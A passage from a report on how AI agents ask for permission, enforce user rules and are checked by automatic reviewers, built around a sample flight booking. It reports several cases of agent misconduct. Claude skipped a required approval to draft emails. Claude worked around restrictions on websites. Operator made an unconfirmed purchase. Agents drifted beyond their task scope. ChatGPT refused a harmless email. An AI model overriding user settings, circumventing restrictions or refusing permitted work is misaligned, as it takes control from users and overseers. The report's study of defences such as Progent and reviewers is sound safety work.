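Michael and Roesner also tested five publicly available agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, its agent mode, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Cowork and Codex run on the desktop and can work with the user's files. For each agent, they started with a clean installation or browser window and a dedicated account. They connected a test Gmail account to the chatbots and gave the desktop agents a folder. They then asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the request under each permission setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

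ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser that had no permission settings. The researchers couldn't approve or deny the agent's actions in advance or as it worked, and it freely took steps that needed approval in chat mode, including opening Gmail. A traveller therefore had no setting to keep the agent out of their email. The lack of settings doesn't show that it would have bought a flight unprompted, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that ChatGPT agent had users take over for sensitive steps such as payment.

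At the other extreme, the chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. ChatGPT also refused to send a harmless email that the researchers had worded like a prompt injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The log is stronger evidence than Claude's explanation, because a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July.

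A draft does little harm, since nobody receives it. If the prompt asked for an email, the draft was also within the user's authority in the sense of the previous section. But the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to make Claude ask first, and Claude decided that the request was permission enough. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off except by removing Claude's access to the tool. A traveller who had linked an inbox and relied on the same setting would have had to guess which actions it covered.

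The researchers couldn't withdraw a folder permission within the Claude Cowork app. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old session from the history restored it, although a warning in the app suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were to change the operating system's settings, where possible, or uninstall the app. If the Lisbon traveller had given Cowork a folder with a scan of their passport, Cowork could still read that folder when anyone reopened the task months later.

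Codex's controls were more transparent. A visible setting, off by default, let an AI model review actions in the user's place, but the setting applied to every tool in the session at once.

The test covered two companies and included no travel bookings. Because the products are closed, the researchers could only infer the internal rules from what the agents did. Their results are good evidence that particular settings failed on particular dates, but they don't show how often such failures happen across the market.

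### What has changed since

OpenAI has closed the clearest gap. It retired agent mode and replaced it with a cloud browser that asks by default before opening a new website. Users can also override the general setting by allowing or blocking individual sites, so a traveller can now block their webmail and still allow the airline's site.

Chat mode's rigid approvals have changed too. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four levels for linked apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow all actions. Not every app or account offers all four, and the standard account-wide menu leaves out "allow all actions". A user can set different levels for two accounts with the same app, so the traveller could let ChatGPT read a personal calendar freely but have it ask each time before reading a work calendar. These settings reduce how often ChatGPT asks, but they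 also let users approve actions before seeing them.

Michael and Roesner reported the email-draft behaviour to Anthropic on July 2. Their paper doesn't mention a response or a fix for either the drafts or the folder permission.

### The permission the user clicks

Some of these failures fit a pattern that Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found in a survey of 18 commercial web agents, presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, the survey found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revoking them. It also found a gap between the permission a user selects on the screen, which Zhang and Wang call interaction-level, and the broader system-level permission that takes effect.

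The Lisbon traveller might click "Allow" so an agent can find one hotel confirmation. If that gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, the traveller has granted interaction-level permission for one email but system-level permission for thousands. The traveller may never notice, because the agent finds the confirmation either way.

The same gap can appear when the traveller tries to take access back. According to OpenAI's help page, changing an app's permission in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the app or revoke the access already granted. If a traveller switches their email from "Allow read actions" to "Always ask", ChatGPT is told to check first, but it stays linked to the mailbox until they disconnect it. In Chrome, deleting the airline from the list of sites where Gemini may sign in stops Gemini from using the saved password, but if the traveller is still signed in to the airline in that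 browser, Gemini can use the open session.

Clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel while Spark is booking a hotel may not cancel the task. Google says that Gemini will try to work out how to proceed, which may mean abandoning the task or continuing it in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the traveller has to click the separate Stop button in Spark's text box.

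## When the agent stops to ask

An agent with access to the traveller's airline account and saved card still has to stop and ask the traveller at some steps. Companies control when it asks through model training, fixed product rules and monitors outside the model, usually in combination.

### Habits, rules and monitors

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, according to the company's report on the agent's safety tests, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A model trained this way can recognise a purchase on a hotel website that its developer has never seen, whatever the button is labelled. But the training doesn't block the purchase if the model fails to ask.

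OpenAI now combines this habit with written instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow a confirmation policy. In ChatGPT, it puts that policy in the system message, which the model receives along with the user's request. OpenAI can rewrite the policy quickly if it finds a problem. Companies that build products on the model can add their own policy, so a travel agency could have the model ask about every fare above $500.

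A fixed product rule can require confirmation whether or not the model asks for it. OpenAI introduced one with ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The model can't complete that check without the traveller. If the dot instead paid with a card saved in the airline account, the payment wouldn't go through Wallet, and another safeguard would have to trigger the pause.

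ChatGPT agent had a different kind of fixed rule, called watch mode. When the agent was on a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account, the product paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch mode required the user to be present, but not to approve particular actions, and it stayed on for the rest of the task. Operator had the same feature, but it evidently didn't prevent the egg purchase, which went through after Fowler had walked away from his computer.

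Monitors are separate systems that look for signs of trouble while the agent works. OpenAI runs one whenever GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, uses tools such as a browser for a customer. If the monitor detects a possible problem, ChatGPT may pause or stop the task so the user can review it, according to iGeeksBlog's *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes this monitoring as asynchronous, meaning it runs alongside the task. An alert could therefore arrive after the agent has bought the ticket.

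Prompt injection particularly threatens a model's trained habit of asking before it buys, because text that gets a model to buy something may also get it to skip asking. Models can also bypass safeguards without an attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Google's list for auto browse

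Google lists the steps at which auto browse should involve the user. As of April 2026, Google said Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. Gemini aims to get confirmation before sending communications, modifying the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. It also needs permission to sign in with a saved password.

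Google doesn't list the actions that need no approval. But it advertises that auto browse can search for deals, compare products and add items to a basket, and none of these is on its list of steps that require the user. The table applies that list to the Lisbon trip.

| Step | What Google's list implies |
|---|---|
| Search for flights and compare them | Runs freely, unless the search counts as submitting a form |
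| Put a flight, seat or bag in the basket | Runs freely |
| Sign in with a saved password | Permission |
| Submit the passenger details | Confirmation |
| Join the airline's loyalty scheme | Take-over, because it creates an account |
| Accept the fare conditions | Take-over |
| Pay | Take-over |
| Email the hotel about a late arrival | Confirmation |
| Add the trip to a calendar | Confirmation |

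A list like this is easy to understand, and it involves the user in most steps that are hard to undo. But the type of action is only a rough guide to what is at stake. Searching for flights means submitting a web form, and so does sending the airline a passport number. Read literally, the list requires confirmation before both, even though the user has already asked for the search and can ignore the results.

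Under the list, some unwanted choices also go unchecked until late in the booking. If Gemini adds a $40 seat, it might not have to pause until the passenger details or the payment page. The traveller will see the seat there only if they check what the airline's total includes.

The listed pauses mostly don't cover reading, except on sites with sensitive financial or health data. If the agent read more than it needed, for example by searching the traveller's inbox for old hotel receipts, it wouldn't clearly trigger any of them. The traveller would be relying on Google's separate restriction of Gemini to relevant sites and actions.

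Google promises only that Gemini "may" hand over a step or "aims to" ask. It also warns that Gemini might ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and tells users to be extra watchful when a mistake could cause problems. A mistake could cause problems in most flight bookings, and a traveller who watches the whole booking saves less time by delegating it.

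### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives booking a trip as an example of a task where asking about every step would often be impractical. The model may act alone, but only within a scope that it and the user both understand. That scope covers which goals the model may pursue, which side effects the user accepts (such as spending money or using data), and when the model must pause.

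The agent has to keep to its scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would produce a much better result, the agent should ask for one. So an agent breaks this rule if it buys travel insurance just because the traveller would probably want it.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the Lisbon booking. A user asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. In the recommended reply, the model states its plan before booking anything. It assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and sets a 24-hour limit for finishing the task. Then it asks whether to start booking if it finds an itinerary that fits.

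For Lisbon, a plan like this could settle in one exchange whether May 12 is the departure date, whether to include a checked bag and whether two separate tickets are acceptable. But the traveller would be approving a budget and some conditions before seeing the flight. An itinerary with a nine-hour layover in Newark could meet all of them if nobody had mentioned layovers. Dots are stricter than OpenAI's example because the user approves every purchase.

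Under a separate rule in the Model Spec, the model should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it could reverse itself. OpenAI counts ticket purchases as side effects, along with emails and web requests that contain sensitive data. Sending a passport number to a hotel therefore counts even if the booking is free.

Before an irreversible step, the agent should also prepare for its plan failing or someone shutting it down partway through. On the Lisbon trip, that is a reason to reserve a cancellable room before buying a non-refundable flight. The agent could also go through the airline's checkout as far as the payment page to check that the fare is still available before committing to a hotel.

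OpenAI added both rules to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which mention no change to them in later updates up to August 18, 2026. When OpenAI explained its approach to the Model Spec in March 2026, it still expected agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. But OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of the company's aims than of what a dot will do at an airline's checkout.

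In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse later. It asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

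### When a question is worth asking

Both companies leave the model to judge many individual cases. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described a general way to make such judgements in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated how likely the user was to want help, then compared the expected benefits of acting, asking and doing nothing.

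A simple version for bookings uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action.
- L is the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action.
- q is the chance that the user catches the error when asked.
- c is the cost of interrupting the user.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user will still miss some errors, so the expected loss is (1 − q) × p × L, plus the cost of the interruption. The question saves q × p × L in expected losses, so the agent should ask if:

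q × p × L > c

Suppose the traveller catches 60% of errors when asked and values the time and attention an interruption takes at $1. The agent has found a non-refundable fare of $420, and there is a 4% chance that the traveller doesn't want it, perhaps because the date is wrong. Asking saves an average of 0.6 × 0.04 × $420 = $10.08, which is far more than $1, so the agent should ask.

If the traveller could cancel the same ticket for $20, the loss would be only $20 and the saving $0.48. The agent should buy the ticket and report the purchase immediately, because the traveller has to notice a mistake in time to cancel.

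Suppose the agent is considering a $12 extra, such as a seat selection, that the traveller has a 30% chance of not wanting. Asking saves 0.6 × 0.30 × $12 = $2.16, so the agent should ask, even though it bought a $420 ticket without asking. The ticket is different because the traveller can get most of its price back, and the agent has a much stronger basis for thinking that they want it.

For the non-refundable fare, asking is worthwhile unless the chance of an error is below about 0.4%, or one booking in 250. The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance to decide to ask. This helps explain why companies can use a fixed rule for payments instead of having the model calculate each time.

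A fixed rule also protects against an agent that misjudges its own reliability. If the agent has taken the return date from the wrong column, it has no evidence of the mistake, so it will estimate a low probability of error and might skip the question that would have exposed it.

The other quantities can be hard to estimate too. Sending a passport number to a comparison site can't be undone, but the harm has no obvious dollar value. The harm from interrupting the traveller also varies with the circumstances. If the traveller is asleep, the agent may have to wait until morning, and the fare could rise by $35 by then.

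The formula only compares asking with acting, so it can't determine what the agent has authority to buy. If the agent were 99% sure that the traveller wanted the $12 seat, asking would save only $0.07, and an agent following the formula would buy the seat without their agreement. Horvitz's option of doing nothing is better here, because the agent can leave out the seat and mention that it is available.

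### How frequent questions make each one less useful

The formula treats q as fixed, but q can fall if the agent asks so often that the user starts approving by reflex. Meta executives warned of this at Muse's launch, and OpenAI gives the same reason for not making a scope too narrow.

Suppose questions about seats, bags and newsletters have lowered q from 0.6 to 0.2 by the time the agent reaches the $420 fare. Asking is still worthwhile, but it now saves $3.36 instead of $10.08. The earlier questions have cost the traveller $6.72 in lost protection, in addition to the interruptions themselves. An agent that counts each interruption as a $1 cost ignores this loss.

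A small loss of attention can make a question harmful. Asking about the $12 extra gains the traveller $1.16, after subtracting $1 for the interruption. At the payment step, each percentage point of q is worth about 17 cents. If the question about the extra reduces q from 60% to 53%, the traveller loses about $1.19 of protection on the flight, slightly more than the $1.16 they gain on the seat.

The formula can also lead an agent to handle inattention badly. With q at 0.2, asking about the $12 extra saves only $0.72, which is less than the interruption costs. An agent following the formula would stop asking and buy the seat, even though the traveller's inattention doesn't make them any more likely to want it. The agent would do better to ask fewer trivial questions earlier in the booking.

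An agent could interrupt the traveller once instead of three times by showing the flight, seat and bag together before payment. But a long summary can hide a mistake, especially if the wrong date appears in small print below the price. The agent would do better to put the dates, total and cancellation terms first.

OpenAI suggests in its developer guide that the model finish all the work it is already authorised to do before it asks for approval. The user then has a concrete result to check. A traveller who is shown "May 13 to May 16, $420, no refunds" is more likely to spot a problem than one who is only asked whether to continue. The agent can also ask about a checked bag while it keeps comparing hotels, so the traveller can answer later without delaying the work.

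### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI measured ChatGPT agent's confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asked. The July 2025 result was 91.0% overall and 100.0% for financial transactions. OpenAI warned that the overall figure was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1% overall, so the newer ChatGPT agent showed no clear improvement by this measure.

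The closest recent figures are in OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI doesn't call these figures "recall" or explain exactly how it calculated them, so small differences from the 2025 results mean little.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
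| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

If the scores are recall and apply to real bookings, an agent with a 98% rate would fail to ask for confirmation before one payment in 50. The Lisbon trip has two payments, so the agent would have about a 4% chance of missing at least one confirmation. With a 93% rate on five other steps that need confirmation, it would have about a 30% chance of missing at least one. These calculations assume that failures are independent and that no product rule catches them, so the risk in an actual product could be much lower.

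OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how often the model causes unintended outcomes. OpenAI tested its models in realistic work environments with email, web browsers and sales software. It made the tests difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It then compared the results with and without the written confirmation policy.

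The written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transaction rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra, the newer model, already had a much lower rate of 6.8% without the policy, and this fell to 4.3% with it.

The policy didn't reduce every type of failure. Astra's rate of disclosing data it should have kept private was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. That difference is probably too small to mean anything, but there is no sign of an improvement. The policy might therefore protect a traveller better against an unwanted ticket than against having their passport number sent to the wrong site.

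OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the 4.3% figure isn't an estimate of how often a dot will make an unauthorised purchase on real trips. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates. Even with the default policy, Astra didn't always stop when it should have.

Dots have their own confirmation policy because they work for long periods and can start tasks themselves. They also have to keep the permissions for different tasks separate. OpenAI tested this by giving a dot a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. The scope of its authority often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten.

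None of these violations was severe. The moderate ones included carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. In the Lisbon example, a dot might mention the traveller's flight details weeks later while arranging something else. Explicit instructions seem to help. In another test, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed partway through a task.

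### Needless questions

Confirmation recall doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% despite being too tedious to use.

Suppose the traveller asks for flights to Lisbon on May 12. The agent fills in the airports and the date, then asks whether it should search. The traveller has already requested the search, and searching doesn't commit them to anything. The question delays the booking and makes the next question slightly easier to ignore, without improving the agent's recall (the share of necessary questions it asks).

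A second measure, precision, is the share of the agent's questions that were necessary. If four steps in a booking need confirmation and the agent asks at those four and 16 others, its recall is 100% but its precision is 20%. OpenAI's confirmation results for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 don't include a precision figure.

When OpenAI launched Operator, people complained about both unnecessary questions and missing ones. Futurism argued that having to approve important steps undermined the idea of an agent acting for its user. It also quoted a Reddit user who was annoyed that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". Asking fewer questions overall wouldn't have satisfied that user, who wanted Operator to ask at the right moments.

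Needless questions are still a problem in 2026. OpenAI tells developers that Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. To reduce "unnecessary approval pauses", OpenAI's guide suggests telling the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks or for actions that only involve reading. With those instructions, an agent could run the Lisbon flight search without asking.

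Another part of the suggested wording could cause trouble in a booking. It tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work, and to keep going until it achieves the intended outcome. An agent told to "help me find a hotel" might then decide that the intended outcome is a reservation. Elsewhere, OpenAI's guide makes an exception for clearly irreversible actions, but that wouldn't cover a hotel booking with free cancellation. A developer who uses these instructions to reduce needless questions should also check whether the agent has started to skip necessary ones.

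### Trained to ask, with no settings to change

ChatGPT's agent mode reliably asked before purchases in OpenAI's tests, but Michael and Roesner found that it had no permission settings. OpenAI may have changed the product in the roughly ten months between these results, but they are compatible even if it did not. OpenAI chose which kinds of action required confirmation and trained the model to pause before them. Users saw the confirmations but had no menu for adding or removing any.

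The training also covered fewer actions than a full set of permissions would. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it changed something in the outside world, and opening Gmail to read a message doesn't do that. The agent could therefore ask before every purchase but still open the traveller's inbox without asking.

A traveller with unusual preferences has less control under this arrangement. They could write "ask me before you give anyone my passport number" in the request, and the model would probably follow it. But they would be relying on the model to keep following the instruction through dozens of pages. A setting enforced by ordinary software could block the form until the traveller approved it.

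Adjustable confirmations don't always give the traveller this control either. OpenAI sets the confirmation policy for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, and developers can customise it in their own products. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI also describes workplace controls over when a person must confirm a consequential action. For a business trip to Lisbon, the employer might therefore decide which steps the traveller has to approve.

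## Rules set in advance and automatic review

A traveller who doesn't want to answer a question at every step can set standing rules, each of which determines in advance whether the agent may take a whole class of actions, must ask first or must never take them. The company behind the agent can also use automatic review, in which a second AI model checks a proposed action and decides whether it may run or must go to the user. Dots and Muse both offer some version of each.

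### From a sentence to a program

The Chicago traveller might tell the agent, "Up to $600 for the flight, ask about extras, never share my passport except with the airline." A human assistant could start work straight away, but software that has to enforce this instruction first needs "the flight", "extras" and "the airline" defined by things it can compare, such as amounts and web addresses.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for such definitions. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions with named inputs. A payment tool, for example, might take a merchant, an amount and a currency. Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its inputs, and sets a fallback for the calls it blocks. The fallback can stop the agent, leave the decision to the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

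If the agent had separate tools for paying, adding extras and sending a passport number, the traveller's sentence could become these rules:

| The traveller's words | Rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $600 for the flight | Allow a payment if the item is a flight, the currency is dollars and the amount is 600 or less | Return an error |
| Ask about extras | Forbid adding any extra | Let the traveller decide |
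| Never share my passport except with the airline | Forbid sending the number if the web address isn't the airline's; allow it if it is | Return an error |

Progent has no separate "ask" rule, so asking is written as a ban that falls back to asking the user. The passport number needs both a permission to send it to the airline and a ban on sending it anywhere else. The permission is needed because Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent applies bans before permissions, so the ban still holds if the traveller later lets the agent fill in any form.

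Ordinary code between the agent and its tools enforces these rules. When the agent tries to pay, the code looks up the rules for the payment tool and checks the bans first, then the permissions. It blocks the payment if a ban applies or if no permission does, whatever the agent's reasons for paying. Text planted in a hotel review might get the agent to try to send the user's passport number to an attacker's site, but the code would still check the site's address against the rules and block the request.

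### Where the translation goes wrong

The code can check only the amount it receives. If the limit is $600 and a booking site adds $56 in taxes to a $585 fare at checkout, the total is $641. A payment tool that reads the final total will block the purchase. But if the agent enters the $585 fare from the search results, the code will allow it. A limit enforced by the card network would still block the purchase, because it applies to the actual charge.

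A rule that ignored the currency would allow a €540 fare, although it costs $621 at $1.15 to the euro. The rule in the table accepts only prices in dollars, so it blocks that fare, but it also blocks a €400 fare that costs only $460. Converting the price to dollars first solves both problems, but somebody has to choose an exchange rate and decide whether to count the card's foreign transaction fee.

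The cheapest fare may also be on a travel agency's site that requires a passport number to issue the ticket. The code blocks the agency because it isn't the airline. That follows the traveller's words, but the agency would pass the number to the airline, and a traveller who was mainly worried about comparison sites might not mind. It is also unclear which company counts as "the airline" when one sells the ticket and another operates the flight.

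An agent can exceed the $600 budget by buying separate tickets. If it books the outbound flight on one airline for $350 and the return on another for $350, the trip costs $700, but each payment is under the limit. Progent's conditions apply to the inputs of a single call, so something else would have to keep a running total to enforce a limit on the whole trip.

It is safer to translate an unclear phrase into a narrow rule and send blocked purchases to the traveller with the reason, such as "this fare is in euros and your limit is in dollars". If the rule wrongly blocks a purchase, the traveller only has to answer a question or, at worst, misses a good fare. Wrongly allowing a purchase costs money, and the traveller may not notice until the card statement arrives.

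### Rules written by a model

Few travellers would write rules like those in the table. In Progent, a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent has read any web page or email that could contain planted instructions. These initial rules are sometimes too narrow. For example, the airline's checkout may send the payment through another company that the rules don't cover. The model can then propose an update, but by that point it may have read an attacker's text.

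Shi and colleagues handle this by comparing the old rules with the new ones mathematically. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. An updated set of rules, P′, takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update to the rules takes effect without approval only if it allows nothing that the old rules blocked. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks this for each tool. If the update limits the $600 permission to one airline, it takes effect immediately. If it adds a travel agency to the sites that may receive the passport number, it needs approval. Whatever the model has read, the agent's permissions can't expand until someone agrees.

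Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, including travel reservations, in which attackers plant instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. The researchers had the system approve every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver stopped nothing and most of the reduction came from the rules the model wrote. A user who refused suspicious expansions should be safer, and wouldn't have to answer often, since only 6% of updates needed approval. Both the agent and the rule writer used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

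*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them. It also warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver detects such an update, but the user still has to refuse it.

Shi and colleagues say Progent also doesn't cover attacks that trick an agent into preferring one permitted option over another. If planted text steers the agent to a $595 fare when a $450 one is available, the payment still satisfies the traveller's budget rule.

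### Checking requests in the browser

Progent suits an agent that has a tool called "pay". A browsing agent more often has tools such as "click" and "type". It uses the same click tool to open a calendar and to buy a ticket, so a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish these actions.

*ceLLMate* (2025) presents a sandbox, or restricted environment, that checks the HTTP requests a browser sends to a website to load a page or submit a form. An "agent sitemap" links a site's requests to what they do, so a rule can refer to an action such as buying a ticket. The browser enforces the rules regardless of which model runs the agent. A version built on Chrome blocked entire classes of prompt injection and barely slowed the browser.

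This could help a traveller who wants an agent to check their miles but not buy anything. The site permissions for dots can't separate those two actions. A sandbox like ceLLMate could allow the request for the miles balance and block the purchase, even though the traveller's login permits both.

The main practical difficulty is that somebody has to write a sitemap for every airline and hotel site and revise it when the site changes. If a request is missing from the sitemap, blocking it could break the checkout, but allowing it could let a purchase through.

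ceLLMate also uses a language model to choose the rules for each task, and the reasoning models in its tests did so with high accuracy. The model could still misunderstand what the traveller wants. But once it has chosen the rules, it plays no part in enforcing them, so a planted instruction on a later page can't get it to make an exception.

### Predicting what the user would allow

A model can also predict the user's decision directly. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's decisions about whether an agent may use their data. Decisions varied with the context, but within a context each person was fairly consistent and tended to agree with other participants. The researchers used these patterns to train a model that predicts a user's future decisions.

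The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when it was highly confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% without the user's past decisions. Adding one to four past decisions raised accuracy by 10.8%, so a new user would need to answer only a few questions before the predictions improved.

These accuracy rates are low for a booking. If the Lisbon trip involves five decisions about personal data and each prediction has an independent 85.1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is about 55%. Even if all five are high-confidence predictions, that chance is about 25%.

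Prediction is more useful where the traveller's rules leave a gap. The Lisbon sentence doesn't cover phone numbers, so an agent could reasonably infer from past bookings that the hotel may have the traveller's number. But the traveller ruled out sharing the passport with anyone except the airline, so the agent should ask before sharing it with the travel agency, even if it predicts with high confidence that the traveller would make an exception.

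### Rules that outlast the trip

A rule made for one booking may not suit the next. If the $600 limit stays in place after the Lisbon trip, the agent could spend $590 on a flight to Denver that normally costs $200. The same limit might block every reasonable fare to Tokyo. If the traveller later books for a family of four, somebody has to decide whether the $600 is per person. The passport rule should last longer, but only if its translation refers to whichever airline the traveller is flying with. If it contains the Lisbon airline's web address, it will block the next airline.

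Something similar has happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", the name of a programming language. Someone might add this rule to avoid approving the same harmless script repeatedly, but it also allows other Python programs, including ones that delete or upload files.

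Limiting a permission to one trip or one week, as Muse allows, avoids much of this problem. Choosing "ask" also avoids it, but only by postponing the decision. In the trial reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "ask" for most of their rules.

### A second model checks the action

OpenAI governs dots through general rules about when they may act, Custom Rules in which users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. The Chicago traveller could enter the Lisbon sentence as a Custom Rule, but how much protection it gives depends on what enforces it. If a model interprets the rule, the dot will usually follow the $600 limit, but the approval screen for purchases is a more reliable safeguard.

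OpenAI has published figures for automatic review in Codex. Codex usually works inside a sandbox on the user's computer. To act outside it, for example by contacting a website, Codex can send a request to a separate model, which approves or rejects the action based on what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effects. Trębacz and colleagues separated reviewing actions from carrying out tasks because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

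In an illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After those rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720.

The reviewer also did well in OpenAI's tests of deliberately dangerous cases. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. It stopped 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It therefore let through almost one in ten of the overeager cases, which involved no attacker and most resemble overreach in a travel booking.

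A traveller might want a stricter reviewer than this one, which OpenAI designed to block serious or hard-to-reverse harm. It could easily approve an unwanted $80 insurance policy. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had themselves approved. This is good evidence that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users accept, but much weaker evidence that its approvals were wise, since some of those users may have clicked without reading.

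Booking a trip also differs from writing code because an airline has to receive the traveller's details and money, whereas a coding agent can do most of its work in a sandbox. The requests that OpenAI's Codex reviewer handles include a browser's access to a new website. In a booking, that check would come well before payment, so a booking agent built the same way would need another check at the checkout.

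### Sentinel in Muse

Meta runs Muse in a separate virtual machine for each user, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, and checks Muse's actions before they leave it. Axios reported that a system called Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's description: "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it."

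Sentinel's review covers more actions than a confirmation before each purchase would. If Muse put the traveller's passport number in a hotel's form, the form would have to pass Sentinel even if the booking were free. Sentinel also controls Muse's access to linked services, so it could in principle stop an unnecessary search of the traveller's inbox. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse can't override Sentinel. An attacker who took control of Muse through a prompt injection would still have to get each harmful action past Sentinel.

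Sentinel can protect users only from actions it has grounds to refuse. Fast Company Middle East describes it as an agent that checks whether Muse's actions and outputs meet privacy thresholds, and asks the user when needed. Muse already had Sentinel at the time of Matt Robb's keyboard sale. A check against his "always allow" permissions would probably have let his address through, and a privacy check would have had little reason to stop the false message that he was there, since it contained no private data.

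### What the user can see and override

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can choose what the dot does on its own, review its work, change its direction and pause it at any time. Muse keeps a record of its actions. With either product, the traveller can tighten the rules before booking and inspect the results afterwards.

Neither control helps much at the moment a reviewer makes a mistake. If the reviewer wrongly rejects the hotel booking, the traveller will probably notice, because the agent stops or asks for help. But the booking carries on as normal if the reviewer wrongly approves sending the passport number. The traveller would have to look through the record to find the error, and by then the hotel would have the number.

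The user also has to trust the company that runs the reviewer. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton of Meta acknowledged that the company could technically look inside a user's virtual machine, although its policies forbid this. Meta plans a version in which the user holds the keys and Meta can't see inside.

### Firm limits and judgement

Standing rules work best for limits that the traveller can state exactly, such as an amount or a recipient. The traveller can set them in advance, without the pressure of a countdown clock at checkout, and ordinary code applies them the same way every time. But nobody can foresee every case. The traveller who wrote the Lisbon sentence, for example, wasn't thinking about travel agencies or euros. Longer rules would cover more cases, but they would take longer to write and contain more mistakes. Sending every unforeseen case to the traveller is safe,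 but it brings back the questions that the rules were meant to remove.

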